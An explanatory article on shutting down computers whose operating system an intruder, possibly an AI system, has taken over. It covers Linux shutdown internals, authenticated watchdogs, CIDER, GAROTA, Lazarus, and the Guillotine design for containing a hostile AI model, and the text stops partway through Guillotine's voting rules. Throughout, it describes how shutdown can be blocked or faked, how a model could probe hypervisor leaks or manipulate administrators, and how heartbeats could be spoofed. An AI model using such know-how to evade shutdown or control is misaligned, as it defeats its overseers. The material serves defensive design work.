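# Hardware shutdown for computers whose operating system has been taken over

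## What an operating system controls and what lies outside it

Hardware shutdown means stopping a computer, or cutting it off from other computers, by a means that its operating system does not control. The operating system (Windows, Linux or iOS, for example) divides the processor and memory among all other programs and operates the disks, screen and network card. It also carries out the ordinary shutdown command, so an intruder who controls the operating system can make it ignore that command. The intruder may be a person using malware or an AI system that has gained administrator rights on the machine it runs on.

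The deepest takeovers reach the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with the highest privileges. In *Neverland*, a proposal for locking parts of memory in hardware, Yitbarek and Austin (2019) counted more than 200 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that came to light in 2017, and thought it impractical to remove every such flaw from software as large as the kernel. Malware with kernel privileges can control the whole system and hide from every other program on it, so defensive software running on top of the kernel is no longer reliable.

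Engineers have therefore moved parts of the shutdown out of the operating system and into the control of a second processor, a timer, a memory chip that running software cannot rewrite, a switch inside the processor chip, or a person who can unplug the machine. Judging these methods requires knowing what the operating system can and cannot control.

### From the click to the power circuit

On Linux, for example, when a user clicks "Power Off", the desktop software calls the PowerOff method in logind, a background service that manages log-ins and power, as a participant in the forum thread *Gnome logout dialog ignores inhibitors?* describes. An intruder with full control can replace either program and block the request.

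A shutdown request can stall in logind, part of the systemd suite of system software, even with no intruder present. According to systemd's *Inhibitor Locks*, ordinary programs may register a lock against shutdown. A disc-burning program can block shutdown until the disc is complete, though a user with enough privileges can override the block. A program with unsaved work can delay shutdown, for five seconds by default. Another type of lock stops logind from handling the physical power key.

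Next, systemd stops the running services and hands over to a small program that only handles shutdown. That program kills the remaining processes and detaches the disks, according to the Linux manual page *systemd-poweroff.service(8)*. It then runs every program in a certain directory and waits for them to finish, so a program that hangs there delays the power-off. Finally, it sends the kernel a single request, which only an administrator account may make. According to the manual page *reboot(2)*, the power-off version of this request removes all power from the system "if possible". A related version halts the system without removing power. Both lose any data not already written to disk, which is the main reason for shutting down through the operating system.

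The kernel completes a shutdown by writing the machine's code for "soft off" into a control register, a small store inside the chip, along with a bit that starts the process, as UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping* describes. This step is governed by ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface), an industry standard whose purpose, according to UEFI Forum's *Introduction* to it, is power management directed by the operating system. On PCs with the Core Series 3 processors that Intel (2026) documents, the processor changes the signal on its output pins after this write, and circuits on the motherboard can use that signal to cut power to the processor core and the memory.

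Everything before that write is software that the kernel runs or can alter. An intruder in the kernel can drop the command at any step, or run all the visible steps and omit the write. Firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system, can intervene even later. A chipset manual from Intel (2007) describes a setting under which the write calls firmware instead of powering the machine down, and Intel still lists the same event in 2026.

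Software also produces the signs by which a user recognises a shutdown. In January 2022 the security company ZecOps demonstrated NoReboot, a fake iPhone shutdown. According to The Record's *Threat actors can simulate iPhone reboots and keep iOS malware on a device*, the code darkened the screen, silenced calls and notifications, turned off the camera light and touch feedback, and later played a false start-up screen, all while the phone kept running. A restart normally clears an iPhone of malware that lives only in memory, but Schneier (2022), in *Faking an iPhone Reboot*, points out that malware using this technique survives because the restart never happens. ZecOps said it had found no easy way to hijack a forced restart, which takes place in hardware.

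### Switching off without the operating system

PCs can also be forced off with the power button. A short press only notifies the operating system, which can ignore it. Under the UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification*, if the button is held for four seconds or more, the hardware moves the machine to soft off whatever the software is doing. Intel describes the transition as having "no dependence on processor or any other subsystem". However, the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, can lengthen the required hold from four seconds to as many as 14, and the chip may take about 1.3 seconds more to begin the transition.

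Overheating triggers a faster power-down, in which the processor skips the normal sequence and drives the power-down outputs within a microsecond of detecting the overheat signal. Intel explains that a very hot chip may no longer execute properly, so a power-down that relied on components exchanging signals might never complete. The same reasoning applies to a hijacked operating system, because a protective action should not depend on the part that has failed.

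Hardware routes can also fail for ordinary reasons. In 2021 a developer reported on a mailing list that holding the power button did not turn off a server, whose fan kept running and whose processor stayed hot. Bills (2021), an Intel engineer, replied in *press the power button for a long time* that holding the button should force the shutdown in hardware and that this was apparently not happening on that machine. Bills also explained that the server's management controller detects that the host is off when a "power good" signal drops. A drop in this signal is better evidence of a shutdown than anything on a screen.

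In soft off, parts of the machine may still have power, and a remote signal can start it again. After a forced power-off, an alarm set on the machine's clock cannot wake the Intel processor, but Intel lists a network wake signal and the chip's management engine, a small separate processor, among the things that can. Only a complete loss of power prevents all of this, and software cannot cause one. When the power returns, a stored setting determines whether the machine starts by itself.

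### The layers beneath and beside

| Layer | What it does | Can the operating system write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Runs whole operating systems as guests on one machine | No, unless the hypervisor has a flaw; many machines have none |
| Firmware | Starts the machine and handles some events beneath the operating system | Sometimes, depending on how the manufacturer has locked the chip that holds it |
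| Management controller | Switches a server on and off and reinstalls its software | Not by design, though the two usually exchange messages |
| Reset line | Restarts the processor when a signal arrives on a wire | Not to the wire, but to some settings that govern the reset |
| Power supply | Delivers current | It can request soft off, but cannot prevent a cut upstream |
| Network link | Carries traffic to other machines | To its own network card, but not to a separately managed switch at the far end of the cable |

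Of the table's "no" answers, the one for the hypervisor is the weakest. Yitbarek and Austin consider defences in a hypervisor harder to attack than defences in the kernel, which an attacker can switch off through a single kernel flaw. But a hypervisor is also a large program, and they point to several serious vulnerabilities that researchers found in Microsoft's Hyper-V in 2018 alone. For firmware, the answer varies by machine. Intel's datasheet lists an attempted write to the BIOS among the events that can alert the firmware, which implies that software can at least attempt the write and that protection depends on how the maker configured the machine.

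Intel says the processor "attempts" a "graceful" reset when it receives the reset signal, which is weaker wording than Intel uses for holding down the power button. A register bit determines whether the machine simply restarts or goes through a full power cycle. The management engine can keep the network chip powered while the rest of the machine is off.

A control is out-of-band when it uses a processor, wire or network that the main operating system neither runs nor controls. The most common example in data centres is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board. In *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, Xu, Huber and colleagues write that such equipment lets administrators reinstall software on servers whatever state the servers are in, over either a dedicated network port or a special channel through a shared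 one. They also judge it too expensive for cheap connected devices, so those devices need simpler parts. A BMC also runs software of its own, which has had flaws.

### Latches, watchdogs and heartbeats

A latch is a hardware lock that software can close but only a reset can open. Modern processors can block an ordinary program's code from running with kernel privileges, but the kernel controls that feature and no latch protects it, so a compromised kernel can turn it off. Yitbarek and Austin's design prevents this by having the hardware lock the kernel's code and certain settings once the machine has started. Only a reboot unlocks them.

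Read-only memory is storage whose contents running software cannot change. The manufacturer may fix the contents permanently, or a hardware latch may block writes to ordinary storage each time the machine starts. Both give much the same protection against an intruder who arrives after start-up, provided the latch takes effect before any untrusted code runs.

A watchdog timer is a hardware countdown that resets the computer unless something restarts the count in time. Engineers use watchdogs to recover machines that have frozen. An ordinary watchdog is little use against an intruder, because local software restarts the count and a hijacked operating system can keep doing so indefinitely. An authenticated watchdog timer prevents this because only a cryptographically protected message from a remote controller can restart it. This periodic message is called a heartbeat. If it stops arriving,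 the computer shuts down, much as a dead-man's switch stops a train when the driver lets go.

A mechanism's trusted computing base is every component that must work correctly for the mechanism's guarantee to hold. A smaller base leaves fewer places for a flaw. Xu and colleagues found that guaranteeing recovery requires a larger base than guaranteeing secrecy. The trusted code for recovery must include enough of a storage driver and a network connection to fetch and install new software, while a wall breaker needs neither.

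### What a read-only fail-safe daemon has to be

A "read-only fail-safe daemon" would be a background program whose shutdown code is kept in read-only memory so that nobody can tamper with it. Read-only storage does not ensure that the code will run, however. The operating system controls what the processor runs next, so an intruder who has taken it over can prevent the shutdown routine from ever being called.

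*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021), which presents a design for very small processors, describes a limit shared by a family of earlier security devices. Those devices could prove to a distant controller that an update or a reset had taken place, but they could not force one, because malware in charge of the device could discard the request before it reached the protected code. GAROTA adds a trigger that software cannot control. The trigger may be a timer, a button or sensor, or the arrival of a network packet, and when it fires, the hardware hands the processor to the protected code.

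The trigger also needs protection. Settings in the processor determine which code runs in response to each event, so an intruder who could change those settings could disable the trigger without changing the code. GAROTA protects the settings and stops other software from interrupting the protected code or changing the data memory while that code runs. If anything does interfere, the device resets and runs the protected code first.

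Xu and colleagues reach a similar result by using the reset itself. Their trusted code runs immediately after a reset, before any other software, then closes its latches and gives up the processor until the next reset. Trusted and untrusted code never run at the same time, so no mechanism is needed to isolate them from each other while they run. The scheme assumes that a reset leaves the machine in a clean state. Any other active component that can write to memory or reset the processor must therefore reset along with the processor.

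### Halting, isolating and restoring

People use "shutdown" for at least three outcomes. Halting computation stops the machine from executing instructions. Cutting communication leaves it running but unable to communicate with other machines. Restoring clean software returns the machine to its owner's control, usually through a reset.

Disconnecting a computer from the network, halting it and removing an intruder's software are separate actions, and doing one does not necessarily accomplish the others. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an air-quality sensor is useless without its internet connection, while a lift controller keeps running the lift. Cutting the link therefore effectively shuts down the sensor but makes little difference to the lift's passengers. Halting a computer leaves the contents of its disk unchanged, so any intruder's software stored there may run again at the next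 start.

Xu and colleagues define a strong standard for restoration, called dominance, under which a remote controller can choose any code and force the device to run it within a bounded time. Their example is a set of traffic lights that must run the new code within one hour. That code might be a repaired version of the normal software or a stopgap that flashes the lights red. The stopgap is sometimes safer, since dark traffic lights are also a hazard.

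### Five tests, and a conflict between two of them

Whichever outcome an operator wants, the mechanism has to pass five tests:

1. An intruder on the machine cannot block the trigger.
2. The intruder cannot alter the code or circuit that does the work.
3. The action ends within a known time.
4. It reaches everything that must stop.
5. Outsiders cannot set it off.

Holding down the power button does well on the first three tests, at least on a machine whose maker has wired the button correctly. It needs no help from the operating system, the hardware carries out the shutdown, and even at the longest setting the shutdown should begin after roughly 15 seconds. It does poorly on the fourth test because it stops only one computer, may leave a management engine and a network chip with power, and does not affect copies of a program on other machines. Its protection against outsiders depends on keeping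 them out of the room.

The fifth test conflicts with the first. Keeping outsiders away from a trigger means checking something before it acts, such as a password, a signature or a key to a cabinet, and anyone who can make that check fail can block the trigger. The conflict appears even in Intel's overheat signal, where the processor ignores pulses shorter than 25 nanoseconds so that electrical noise does not cause a spurious trip (an unneeded shutdown). Noise is easy to filter because a real signal lasts longer, but a hostile outsider can imitate or suppress a real signal.

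If shutdown depends on a command sent over a network, an attacker can prevent it by cutting the link. If the machine instead shuts down when a heartbeat fails to arrive, anyone who can cut the link or flood it with traffic can switch the machine off. Xu and colleagues accept the second risk and limit it by assuming that nobody can block a network forever. They cite a Symantec finding that under 1 per cent of network-layer floods in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. By that figure, a countdown somewhat longer than a day would outlast nearly all such floods, but it would also leave an intruder in control of the machine for up to that long after the heartbeats stopped.

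## Proofs and prototypes on small devices

Much of the evidence that shutdown can work beyond the operating system's reach comes from small internet-connected devices, such as traffic lights, air-quality sensors and lift controllers. A few administrators may look after thousands of them over a wide area, so sending a technician to every infected one is slow and expensive. The devices are also simple enough for a research team to build the whole mechanism and, in one case, to prove parts of it mathematically.

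Xu and colleagues built CIDER to let a remote controller force devices to run code of its choice within a bounded time, an ability called dominance. The controller is a server that the devices' owner runs, often in the cloud. Shutdown is a special case of dominance, because the chosen code can do nothing or only hold the device in a safe state.

### Gated boot and the reset trigger

CIDER has two main parts. Gated boot is a check at start-up that allows only software the controller currently approves to run. The reset trigger forces the device to restart and go through that check, even if the software running on it blocks normal restarts. Both parts are necessary because malware could avoid the check by never restarting the device, and a forced restart without the check would start the malware again.

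In the basic version of CIDER, a start goes as follows:

1. The gated-boot code runs immediately after the reset. It reads a 256-bit secret that is unique to the device and derives from it the keys that prove the device's identity.
2. It closes a read-write latch over the secret, so that no later software can read or change the secret before the next reset.
3. It computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the device's ordinary software, meaning its operating system and applications. It then asks the controller for a nonce, a random number for one use only, and sends back both under the device's signature.
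4. The controller replies with a signed approval or with the identifier of a patch. If the reply names a patch, gated boot downloads and installs it.
5. Gated boot closes a write latch over its own code and data, starts the reset trigger and hands the processor to the ordinary software.

A read-write latch suits secrets because it blocks both reading and writing, while a write latch blocks only writing and suits code that other software may safely read.

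Gated boot replaces unwanted software and then starts the replacement. Secure boot, an older start-up check, refuses to start unexpected software, which leaves an infected device unusable until someone repairs it. Authenticated boot, also older, starts whatever software it finds and reports what it started.

The basic version has three drawbacks. Nothing can postpone its reset timer, so the device may restart in the middle of a critical task. The device must also wait for the network every time it starts. The trusted code includes networking software, which is large and open to attack. The full version deals with the first two drawbacks by giving the ordinary software some work to do. The guarantee holds even if the software fails to do this work, because the device then resets and gated boot takes over.

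### Tickets for running and for restarting

CIDER triggers resets with an authenticated watchdog timer that has three functions. The first starts the countdown and records the controller's public key, and no software can call it again before the next reset. The second issues a nonce. The third accepts a deferral ticket, which the device fetches to postpone the reset and which serves as the heartbeat in this design.

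To obtain a deferral ticket, the ordinary software requests a nonce from the watchdog and sends it to the controller with a signed statement of which software the device started. If the controller approves that software, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of seconds. The ordinary software passes the ticket to the watchdog, which checks the signature and the nonce and adds the seconds to the countdown. If malware withholds the tickets, the device resets. Malware cannot forge a ticket without the controller's private key, and it cannot reuse an old one because the nonce no longer matches.

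Each ticket also shows the software when the next reset is due, so it can save its work or put its surroundings into a safe state first. A controller can issue a short ticket to allow time for an orderly update.

Boot tickets remove the network delay at start-up in a similar way. Gated boot creates a new nonce at every start, and the ordinary software uses it to get permission for the next start in advance. If gated boot later finds a valid boot ticket and an unchanged digest, it starts the software without contacting the controller.

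If there is no valid boot ticket, gated boot runs a separate recovery module that contains the networking software. This module is also treated as untrusted, so gated boot closes every latch and starts the watchdog before running it. The watchdog's countdown lasts seconds or minutes, and an attacker who hijacks the module controls it only until the next reset. If the attacker can hijack it again after each reset, Xu and colleagues propose that the internet provider block the hostile traffic while the device fetches a repaired version.

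A device that cannot reach the controller can start in safe mode, a stripped-down program protected by a write latch. A lift in safe mode would carry passengers with its network card off and its remote diagnostics unavailable.

### Three boards and 23,000 lines

Xu and colleagues implemented CIDER on three boards: a HummingBoard Edge (about $240), a Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 (about $35), and a Nucleo-L476RG (about $15). No existing chip contained an authenticated watchdog, so they ran one on a second small processor that cost less than $3 in volume. Two data wires and a reset wire connected it to the main board. They also wrote a software version for the main processor.

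The latches gave more trouble than the watchdog. On the Raspberry Pi, no reset signal reached the storage chip, so its write latch stayed closed even after a restart, and the team had to solder on a wire. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the main processor, which would have let malware open the latch. The team prevented this with a locking mode that only a secret number can release. Even if a chip's data sheet specifies a latch that only a reset can open, whether the latch works as intended also depends on how the board's maker has wired the reset.

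The trusted code on the HummingBoard comes to about 23,000 lines, of which only some 3,100 are CIDER's own logic. Most of the rest sets up the processor, drives the storage and handles the network. One component, a cryptographic library of 3,600 lines, has been verified by mathematical proof. The other code may still contain bugs, but Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit them only by influencing the conditions in which the code runs, and that CIDER leaves few ways to do so. The trusted start-up code runs from a clean state with nothing else active, and it ignores any outside message that fails the verified signature check.

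The delay at start-up depends on whether the device holds a boot ticket. The times below are in seconds, and the patch was small (4 kilobytes).

| Board | Without CIDER | With a boot ticket | Without a boot ticket | Installing a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | 0.98 | 1.25 | 6.42 | 15.6 |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 8.61 | 20.8 |
| Nucleo-L476RG | 0.01 | 4.35 | 17.5 | 30.2 |

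Fetching tickets hardly slowed the devices once they were running. Benchmark programs ran 0.28% to 0.64% slower with a new ticket every minute, far more often than most uses would need, and at most 0.16% slower with one every five minutes. The team also ran two kinds of ordinary software on each board, including Windows and Linux systems on the larger two, and saw no abnormal behaviour. These experiments measured performance and compatibility, while the case that CIDER withstands an intruder rests on analysis of the design.

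### How long an intruder keeps control

An administrator who discovers an intruder stops issuing tickets, but the device does not reset at once. The longest time the intruder can stay is

L + T + R

where L is the time left on the watchdog, counting any ticket the intruder still holds, T is the countdown that begins at the next start, and R is the time needed to install clean software.

Suppose that T is 24 hours, the example Xu and colleagues give, and that the controller issues one four-hour ticket every four hours. Each ticket replaces the four hours that have just passed, so L never exceeds 24 hours. In the worst case the administrator stops the tickets just after the device has received one:

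- The intruder has up to 24 hours before the first reset.
- If the device already holds a boot ticket, it starts once more without asking the controller. The intruder may return, either from data that the digest does not cover or through the same flaw as before, and has another 24 hours.
- At the second reset the device has no boot ticket. Gated boot contacts the controller and installs the patch, which took between 16 and 30 seconds in the tests.

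The total is slightly more than 48 hours, half of which comes from the boot ticket. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a boot ticket lets compromised software survive one more reset, and suggest a shorter countdown to compensate. If the countdown and the boot ticket each lasted one hour, the total would be about two hours, but a network outage of just over an hour would reset healthy devices.

An intruder gains nothing by hoarding boot tickets before the administrator notices the intrusion, because each ticket works only for the next start. Hoarding unused deferral tickets is little better, as long as the watchdog accepts only its most recent nonce, because each new request then cancels the previous ticket.

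An intruder could, however, build up time on the countdown by collecting tickets. CIDER's watchdog adds each ticket's seconds to the countdown, and its published interface has no upper limit. In one compatibility test, the boards fetched a ticket every 15 seconds. At that rate, an intruder collecting four-hour tickets would add 960 hours, or 40 days, to the countdown every hour. To prevent this, either the controller has to ration tickets or the watchdog has to cap the countdown.

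The calculation also begins only when somebody stops the tickets. CIDER does not detect intruders, and the signed statement that accompanies each request describes the software at start-up. An intruder who breaks in later, without changing the stored program, can keep collecting tickets from a controller that relies on that statement alone.

### A trigger with a proof

CIDER's trigger is always a timer, and most of its trusted code is unverified. Aliaj and colleagues designed GAROTA to respond to other events as well, and kept the mechanism small enough to verify. It suits even simpler devices than CIDER does. Their processors run at 1 to 16 megahertz, and they have a few kilobytes of working memory and usually run a single program with no operating system.

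GAROTA relies on interrupts, the signals that make a processor leave its current task and jump to a particular piece of code. Before the device goes into service, an engineer sets one interrupt to jump to the first instruction of the protected code. A small circuit beside the processor then watches which instruction is running, what is writing to memory and whether interrupts are on. The circuit resets the device if any of the following happens:

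- Anything other than the protected code changes the stored program or the trigger's settings.
- Other software turns interrupts off.
- The processor enters the protected code anywhere except at its first instruction, or leaves it anywhere except at its last.
- Another interrupt arrives, or another component accesses memory directly, while the protected code is running.

Malware cannot keep the protected code from running by resetting the device endlessly, because that code runs first after a reset, with interrupts and direct memory access disabled.

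The verification had two stages. First, a model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, confirmed that each part of the circuit obeys its rule. Second, a theorem prover showed that the rules together imply two properties, given a formal description of how the processor behaves. The first property, "guaranteed trigger", reads

G (trigger → F (the processor is at the first protected instruction))

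where G means "at all times" and F means "at some later moment". Whenever the trigger occurs, in other words, the protected code will eventually start. The second property says that once the code has started, it either runs without interference or starts again from the beginning.

Dominance requires action within a bounded time, but the formula contains no deadline, so the proof shows only that the action will eventually happen. On a simple processor an interrupt normally takes effect almost immediately, but an engineer who needs a guaranteed time has to establish it separately. The proof also doesn't show that the protected code will finish, since some of its intended uses run indefinitely.

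GAROTA needs little extra hardware. Aliaj and colleagues added it to an open version of the MSP430, a common low-power processor, on a chip with reprogrammable circuits. It used 42 more lookup tables (the small blocks that carry out logic on such a chip) and 33 more registers, increases of 2.3% and 4.8%. It also reserved 2 kilobytes of program memory and caused no noticeable slowdown. The model checker took about three seconds to verify the circuit. A manufacturer would have to build the circuit into new chips, whereas CIDER works with chips already on sale.

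The proof assumes that the processor behaves as its specification says, that the engineer has set the trigger correctly, and that nobody tampers with the hardware. For a trigger that depends on the network, it also assumes that nobody jams, floods or cuts the connection. Most importantly, the proof does not cover the protected code itself, so GAROTA guarantees that a shutdown routine will run even if the routine contains a mistake.

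One of the three demonstrations shows how much this leaves to the programmer. In it, a network command resets the device, and malware on the device cannot discard the command. The sample code recognises the command by its first letter and does not check who sent it, so anyone who can send the device a message could restart it. Aliaj and colleagues say that a practical version must authenticate the sender. Of the other two demonstrations, one sounds an alarm when a sensor gets too hot and the other runs a task at regular intervals.

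### Making a protected area act

Many larger processors already have a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone. This is a protected area whose code and data the operating system cannot read or alter. Aliaj and colleagues class both SGX and TrustZone as passive, like the earlier security devices that could prove that an action had happened but not force one. A hijacked operating system can usually keep a shutdown routine inside the protected area from ever running.

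*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) presents Lazarus, a successor to CIDER that needs no second processor. It runs on chips that cost between a few cents and a few dollars and include a version of TrustZone for small devices. Code in TrustZone's protected area controls the chip's ordinary watchdog timer, which other software cannot reach.

Ordinary watchdogs usually count down for a few minutes at most, but a ticket may need to last for hours or weeks, so Lazarus keeps a counter in the protected area. With a one-minute watchdog and a counter set to ten, the protected code restarts the watchdog ten times and then lets it reset the device. A valid ticket sets the counter to a new value instead of adding to the old one, so an intruder on a Lazarus device cannot build up 40 days of credit and can hold at most one unused ticket in addition to the running countdown.

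Huber and colleagues also considered malware that tries to make a device unrecoverable. Such malware might write to the flash memory until it wears out, or put the chip into a deep sleep in which the watchdog's clock stops. In Lazarus, ordinary software can use the memory controller, the power controls and the watchdog only through the protected area. The protected code blocks dangerous requests and can reset the device when it detects abuse.

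On the test chip, Lazarus took up 14% of the flash memory and 2.5% of the working memory. Starting up took less than 1.5 seconds with a boot ticket and about 3.4 seconds without one, and installing a 58-kilobyte update took less than 16 seconds. Fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8% of the processor's time.

Lazarus runs trusted and untrusted code on the same chip at the same time and depends on TrustZone to keep them apart, a risk that CIDER avoids by using a separate watchdog. Huber and colleagues limited the danger by keeping secrets out of the trusted code that stays active, so an intruder who spied on it would learn nothing useful. A manufacturer also has to write a guard for every other component that malware could misuse.

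The prototype left one such component, its Wi-Fi chip, unguarded. The chip is a small computer with its own firmware, and attackers have compromised that model before. An intruder who rewrote the firmware could permanently cut the device off from its controller. Huber and colleagues disabled the chip's update interface and suggested protecting the firmware with a latch, but they assumed in their security analysis that nobody would compromise the chip.

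### The challenge to "unconditional" recovery

The CIDER and Lazarus papers both describe the control these systems offer as unconditional. In *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) dispute this, citing interference with tickets and faults in the device's software. They tested Lazarus because its code is public. Al Atiiq's doctoral thesis, *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), reprints the paper in full.

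In the first test, they placed a router under their control between the device and the controller and let the device start normally. The router then altered the device's messages slightly, so the controller could no longer verify them and issued no tickets. The device reset about a minute later. After the restart, its application waited for a reply from the controller that never came, and the watchdog reset the device an hour later. This cycle repeated as long as the interference lasted.

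The original CIDER and Lazarus designs allow for an attacker who alters messages, but they assume that no attacker can block communication indefinitely. Huber and colleagues cite evidence that flooding attacks typically last less than 48 hours. Al Atiiq replies that a pacemaker or a controller in a nuclear reactor could not wait that long. Network operators can see a flood, but a compromised home router may go unnoticed for longer. CIDER and Lazarus can therefore recover a device only if it has a working network path.

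The second test used a known arithmetic error in how FreeRTOS, the small operating system on the Lazarus prototype, reserves memory. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann changed the Lazarus code so that the device could adjust the size of a network queue while running, and then set the size to an extreme value. The network connection failed to start, no tickets arrived, and the device reset every hour for as long as it kept the bad setting.

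This result is weaker evidence than the first. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann had to modify Lazarus to expose the flaw. They describe it as a weakness in trusted firmware, but Lazarus treats FreeRTOS as untrusted and is designed on the assumption that intruders will take it over. In the published design, a device without a boot ticket should run a separate download program that does not use FreeRTOS and can fetch a repair. They argue more persuasively that when tickets stop arriving, neither the device nor the controller can determine whether the network or the software has failed, and the two problems need different remedies.

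In both tests the watchdog reset the device as designed, and neither test showed an intruder on the device outlasting the countdown. The owner lost the use of the device, which is a serious failure for a pacemaker. For someone who mainly wants to stop hostile software, the first test shows only that outsiders can trigger the watchdog.

### What the redesign gained

Al Atiiq and Gehrmann added two modes to Lazarus. When tickets stop, the device restarts in a check mode, which uses separate code to request a ticket. If the request succeeds, the ordinary software is probably at fault, and the controller can order an update. If it fails, the network is probably at fault, and the device enters a minimal mode that keeps only its essential functions. The device returns to normal once the controller confirms that the connection is restored. The wait between attempts doubles each time, so that an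 attacker cannot make the device switch back and forth by interfering intermittently.

The redesign also replaces boot tickets with a four-byte command that the controller adds to each reply. The command can order an immediate restart, with or without a full check. In the worked example above, this would remove the extra 24 hours. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann call the result "best effort dominance", which is a weaker claim than unconditional recovery.

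The redesign of Lazarus reportedly raised availability under network attack from 1.66% to 99.95% over one hour. The original worked for 59.83 seconds before the reset. The new version worked for 3,598.31 seconds, losing only 1.69 seconds while it changed modes. But both versions provided full service for only about a minute. The new version's uptime includes its minimal mode, which in the prototype only read a sensor and saved the measurements.

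The low figure for the original also depends on its settings. The test used 60-second tickets. With 24-hour tickets, a device that had just received one would have run normally for the whole hour. Xu and colleagues had already proposed a safe mode for network outages, and Huber and colleagues had mentioned one as an option, but the version of Lazarus in the test did not use one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for having a fallback mode than for choosing this particular one.

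The fallback weakens the dead-man's switch because the minimal mode runs without tickets. An outsider who disrupts the network can force a device into this mode, where missing heartbeats no longer reset it. An intruder who then took over the minimal program would not be removed by a timed reset. CIDER's safe mode is less vulnerable to this because a write latch protects the program and the network card can stay off.

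The new prototype has two further weaknesses. The chip's secure memory was too small for the check mode, so the researchers put it in unprotected memory, though Al Atiiq says a real product must protect it. The redesign also adds 23,209 lines of code to Lazarus, about as many as in all of CIDER's trusted code. Al Atiiq considers the added complexity minimal because most of the new code runs only during an attack, but an intruder would be looking for flaws in the code at that same time.

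### Detecting the intruder, and putting the designs to use

CIDER and Lazarus leave open how the controller can detect that a running device has been hijacked. A later paper, *ACFA* (2023), addresses this problem and builds on the ideas in GAROTA. As a program runs, the device records the order in which its instructions execute, and custom hardware periodically interrupts the program to produce a verifiable report for the controller. Malware that takes over a program without changing its stored code can still leave traces in this record. If the controller finds a compromise, the same hardware guarantees that a repair step runs.

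*TRACES* (2024) brings this kind of auditing to existing chips that have TrustZone. Unlike *ACFA*, it doesn't require a manufacturer to design a new processor, but the manufacturer has to rely on the protected area already in the chip. Lazarus differs from GAROTA in roughly the same way.

Al Atiiq knew of no public record of CIDER, Lazarus or anything similar in real-world use, and gave two reasons. Manufacturers use different components and different protected areas, so each product needs its own guards and drivers. Many also keep their operating systems closed, so without a common standard each company would have to develop its own version.

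## Design studies for AI servers

Unlike cheap connected devices, AI servers are expensive enough that their owners can afford separate processors, memory and wiring for the supervisor. They are also harder to supervise than a traffic light, because they exchange large amounts of data with other machines and because the suspect software may be able to study its surroundings, write programs and persuade staff to help it.

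Guillotine is an academic proposal for a computer that could hold a hostile AI model. Sentry is a security system from the chip maker NVIDIA that watches AI agents from a network card.

### Separate processors for the model and its supervisor

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) starts from a weakness of ordinary hypervisors: they usually run on the same processor cores as the guests they supervise, and so share caches and other small memories inside the chip with them. A guest can learn what the hypervisor is doing from the traces it leaves there, and a model trying to escape could use these leaks to look for a way out.

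Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate hardware. Once the machine has started, "model cores" run only the model's code, and the hypervisor's code runs only on "hypervisor cores". The hypervisor also has its own memory, and no wire connects that memory to the model cores. On an ordinary server, the processor instead uses a set of tables to determine which memory a guest may use, and an error there can expose the hypervisor.

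The hypervisor cores do have wires to the model's side. Over private control buses, a hypervisor core can:

- pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power
- read and change the memory and internal state of a paused core
- clear out information that the model may have hidden in the caches
- prevent the model from adding or changing machine code

The ban on new machine code is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself into something more capable. The ban alone would not stop a script from running, because the processor treats a script as data for a program that is already loaded. Mickens and colleagues also mention protecting the memory that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

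A model core cannot operate a disk, a network card or a graphics processor (GPU) directly. It writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which checks the request, operates the device and writes the result to the same area. A filter limits how often the model can send these signals, so that it cannot overwhelm the hypervisor core.

The hypervisor therefore monitors everything that enters or leaves the model and can cut it off at one point. But GPUs do most of the computation for a large model, and every exchange between the model cores and the GPUs would pass through this check, which would slow the model down by an unknown amount.

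### From normal operation to destruction

Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens | How the system returns to service |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the ordinary checks | Already in service |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps fuller logs | Five administrators agree |
| Severed | The model loses all inputs and outputs, but its cores keep their power | Five administrators agree |
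| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables | Five administrators agree, and the cables are reconnected |
| Decapitation | The same, but the switches damage the cables | Five administrators agree, and someone replaces the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cables and cooling | It does not |

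At the severed level, investigators can still read the model's memory or feed it simulated replies to see how it behaves. Going offline stops the computation more reliably, but ordinary working memory loses its contents without power. An operator who suspects a model but does not know what it has done might therefore prefer to sever it first, even though this leaves it powered.

The hypervisor can move itself to a stricter level but not to a looser one. If it fails an internal check or encounters an unexpected hardware error, it restarts into the offline level.

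Guillotine uses a heartbeat to detect failures that its hypervisor cannot report. The hypervisor cores exchange periodic signals with the control console, an administrators' machine with its own wires to those cores. If either side stops receiving the signals, the system goes offline. It stays off until people restore it, whereas a CIDER device restarts when its tickets stop.

Mickens and colleagues do not specify how long the heartbeat must be absent to trigger disconnection, so nobody can calculate how quickly the system would go offline. They also have the console control the switches that disconnect the cables, but do not explain what would operate those switches if the console failed. One solution would be a switch that needs a continuous signal to stay closed and springs open without it.

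The heartbeat also shows only that the sender is running and connected, so a model that took over a hypervisor core could keep sending it.

### Three votes to shut down, five to restore

Seven administrators share control of the console. Any three can move the system to a stricter level, but at least five must agree to move it to a looser one. Mickens and colleagues chose these numbers to favour safety, and in case the model has manipulated some of the administrators.

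If a decision needs k votes out of n, an attacker can pass it by controlling k voters. To block it, the attacker must control n − k + 1, which leaves the others one vote short. For Guillotine, this gives:

| Attacker's aim | Administrators the attacker must control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Force a shutdown | 3 | Three votes are enough |
| Keep the system shut down | 3 | The other four cannot reach five |
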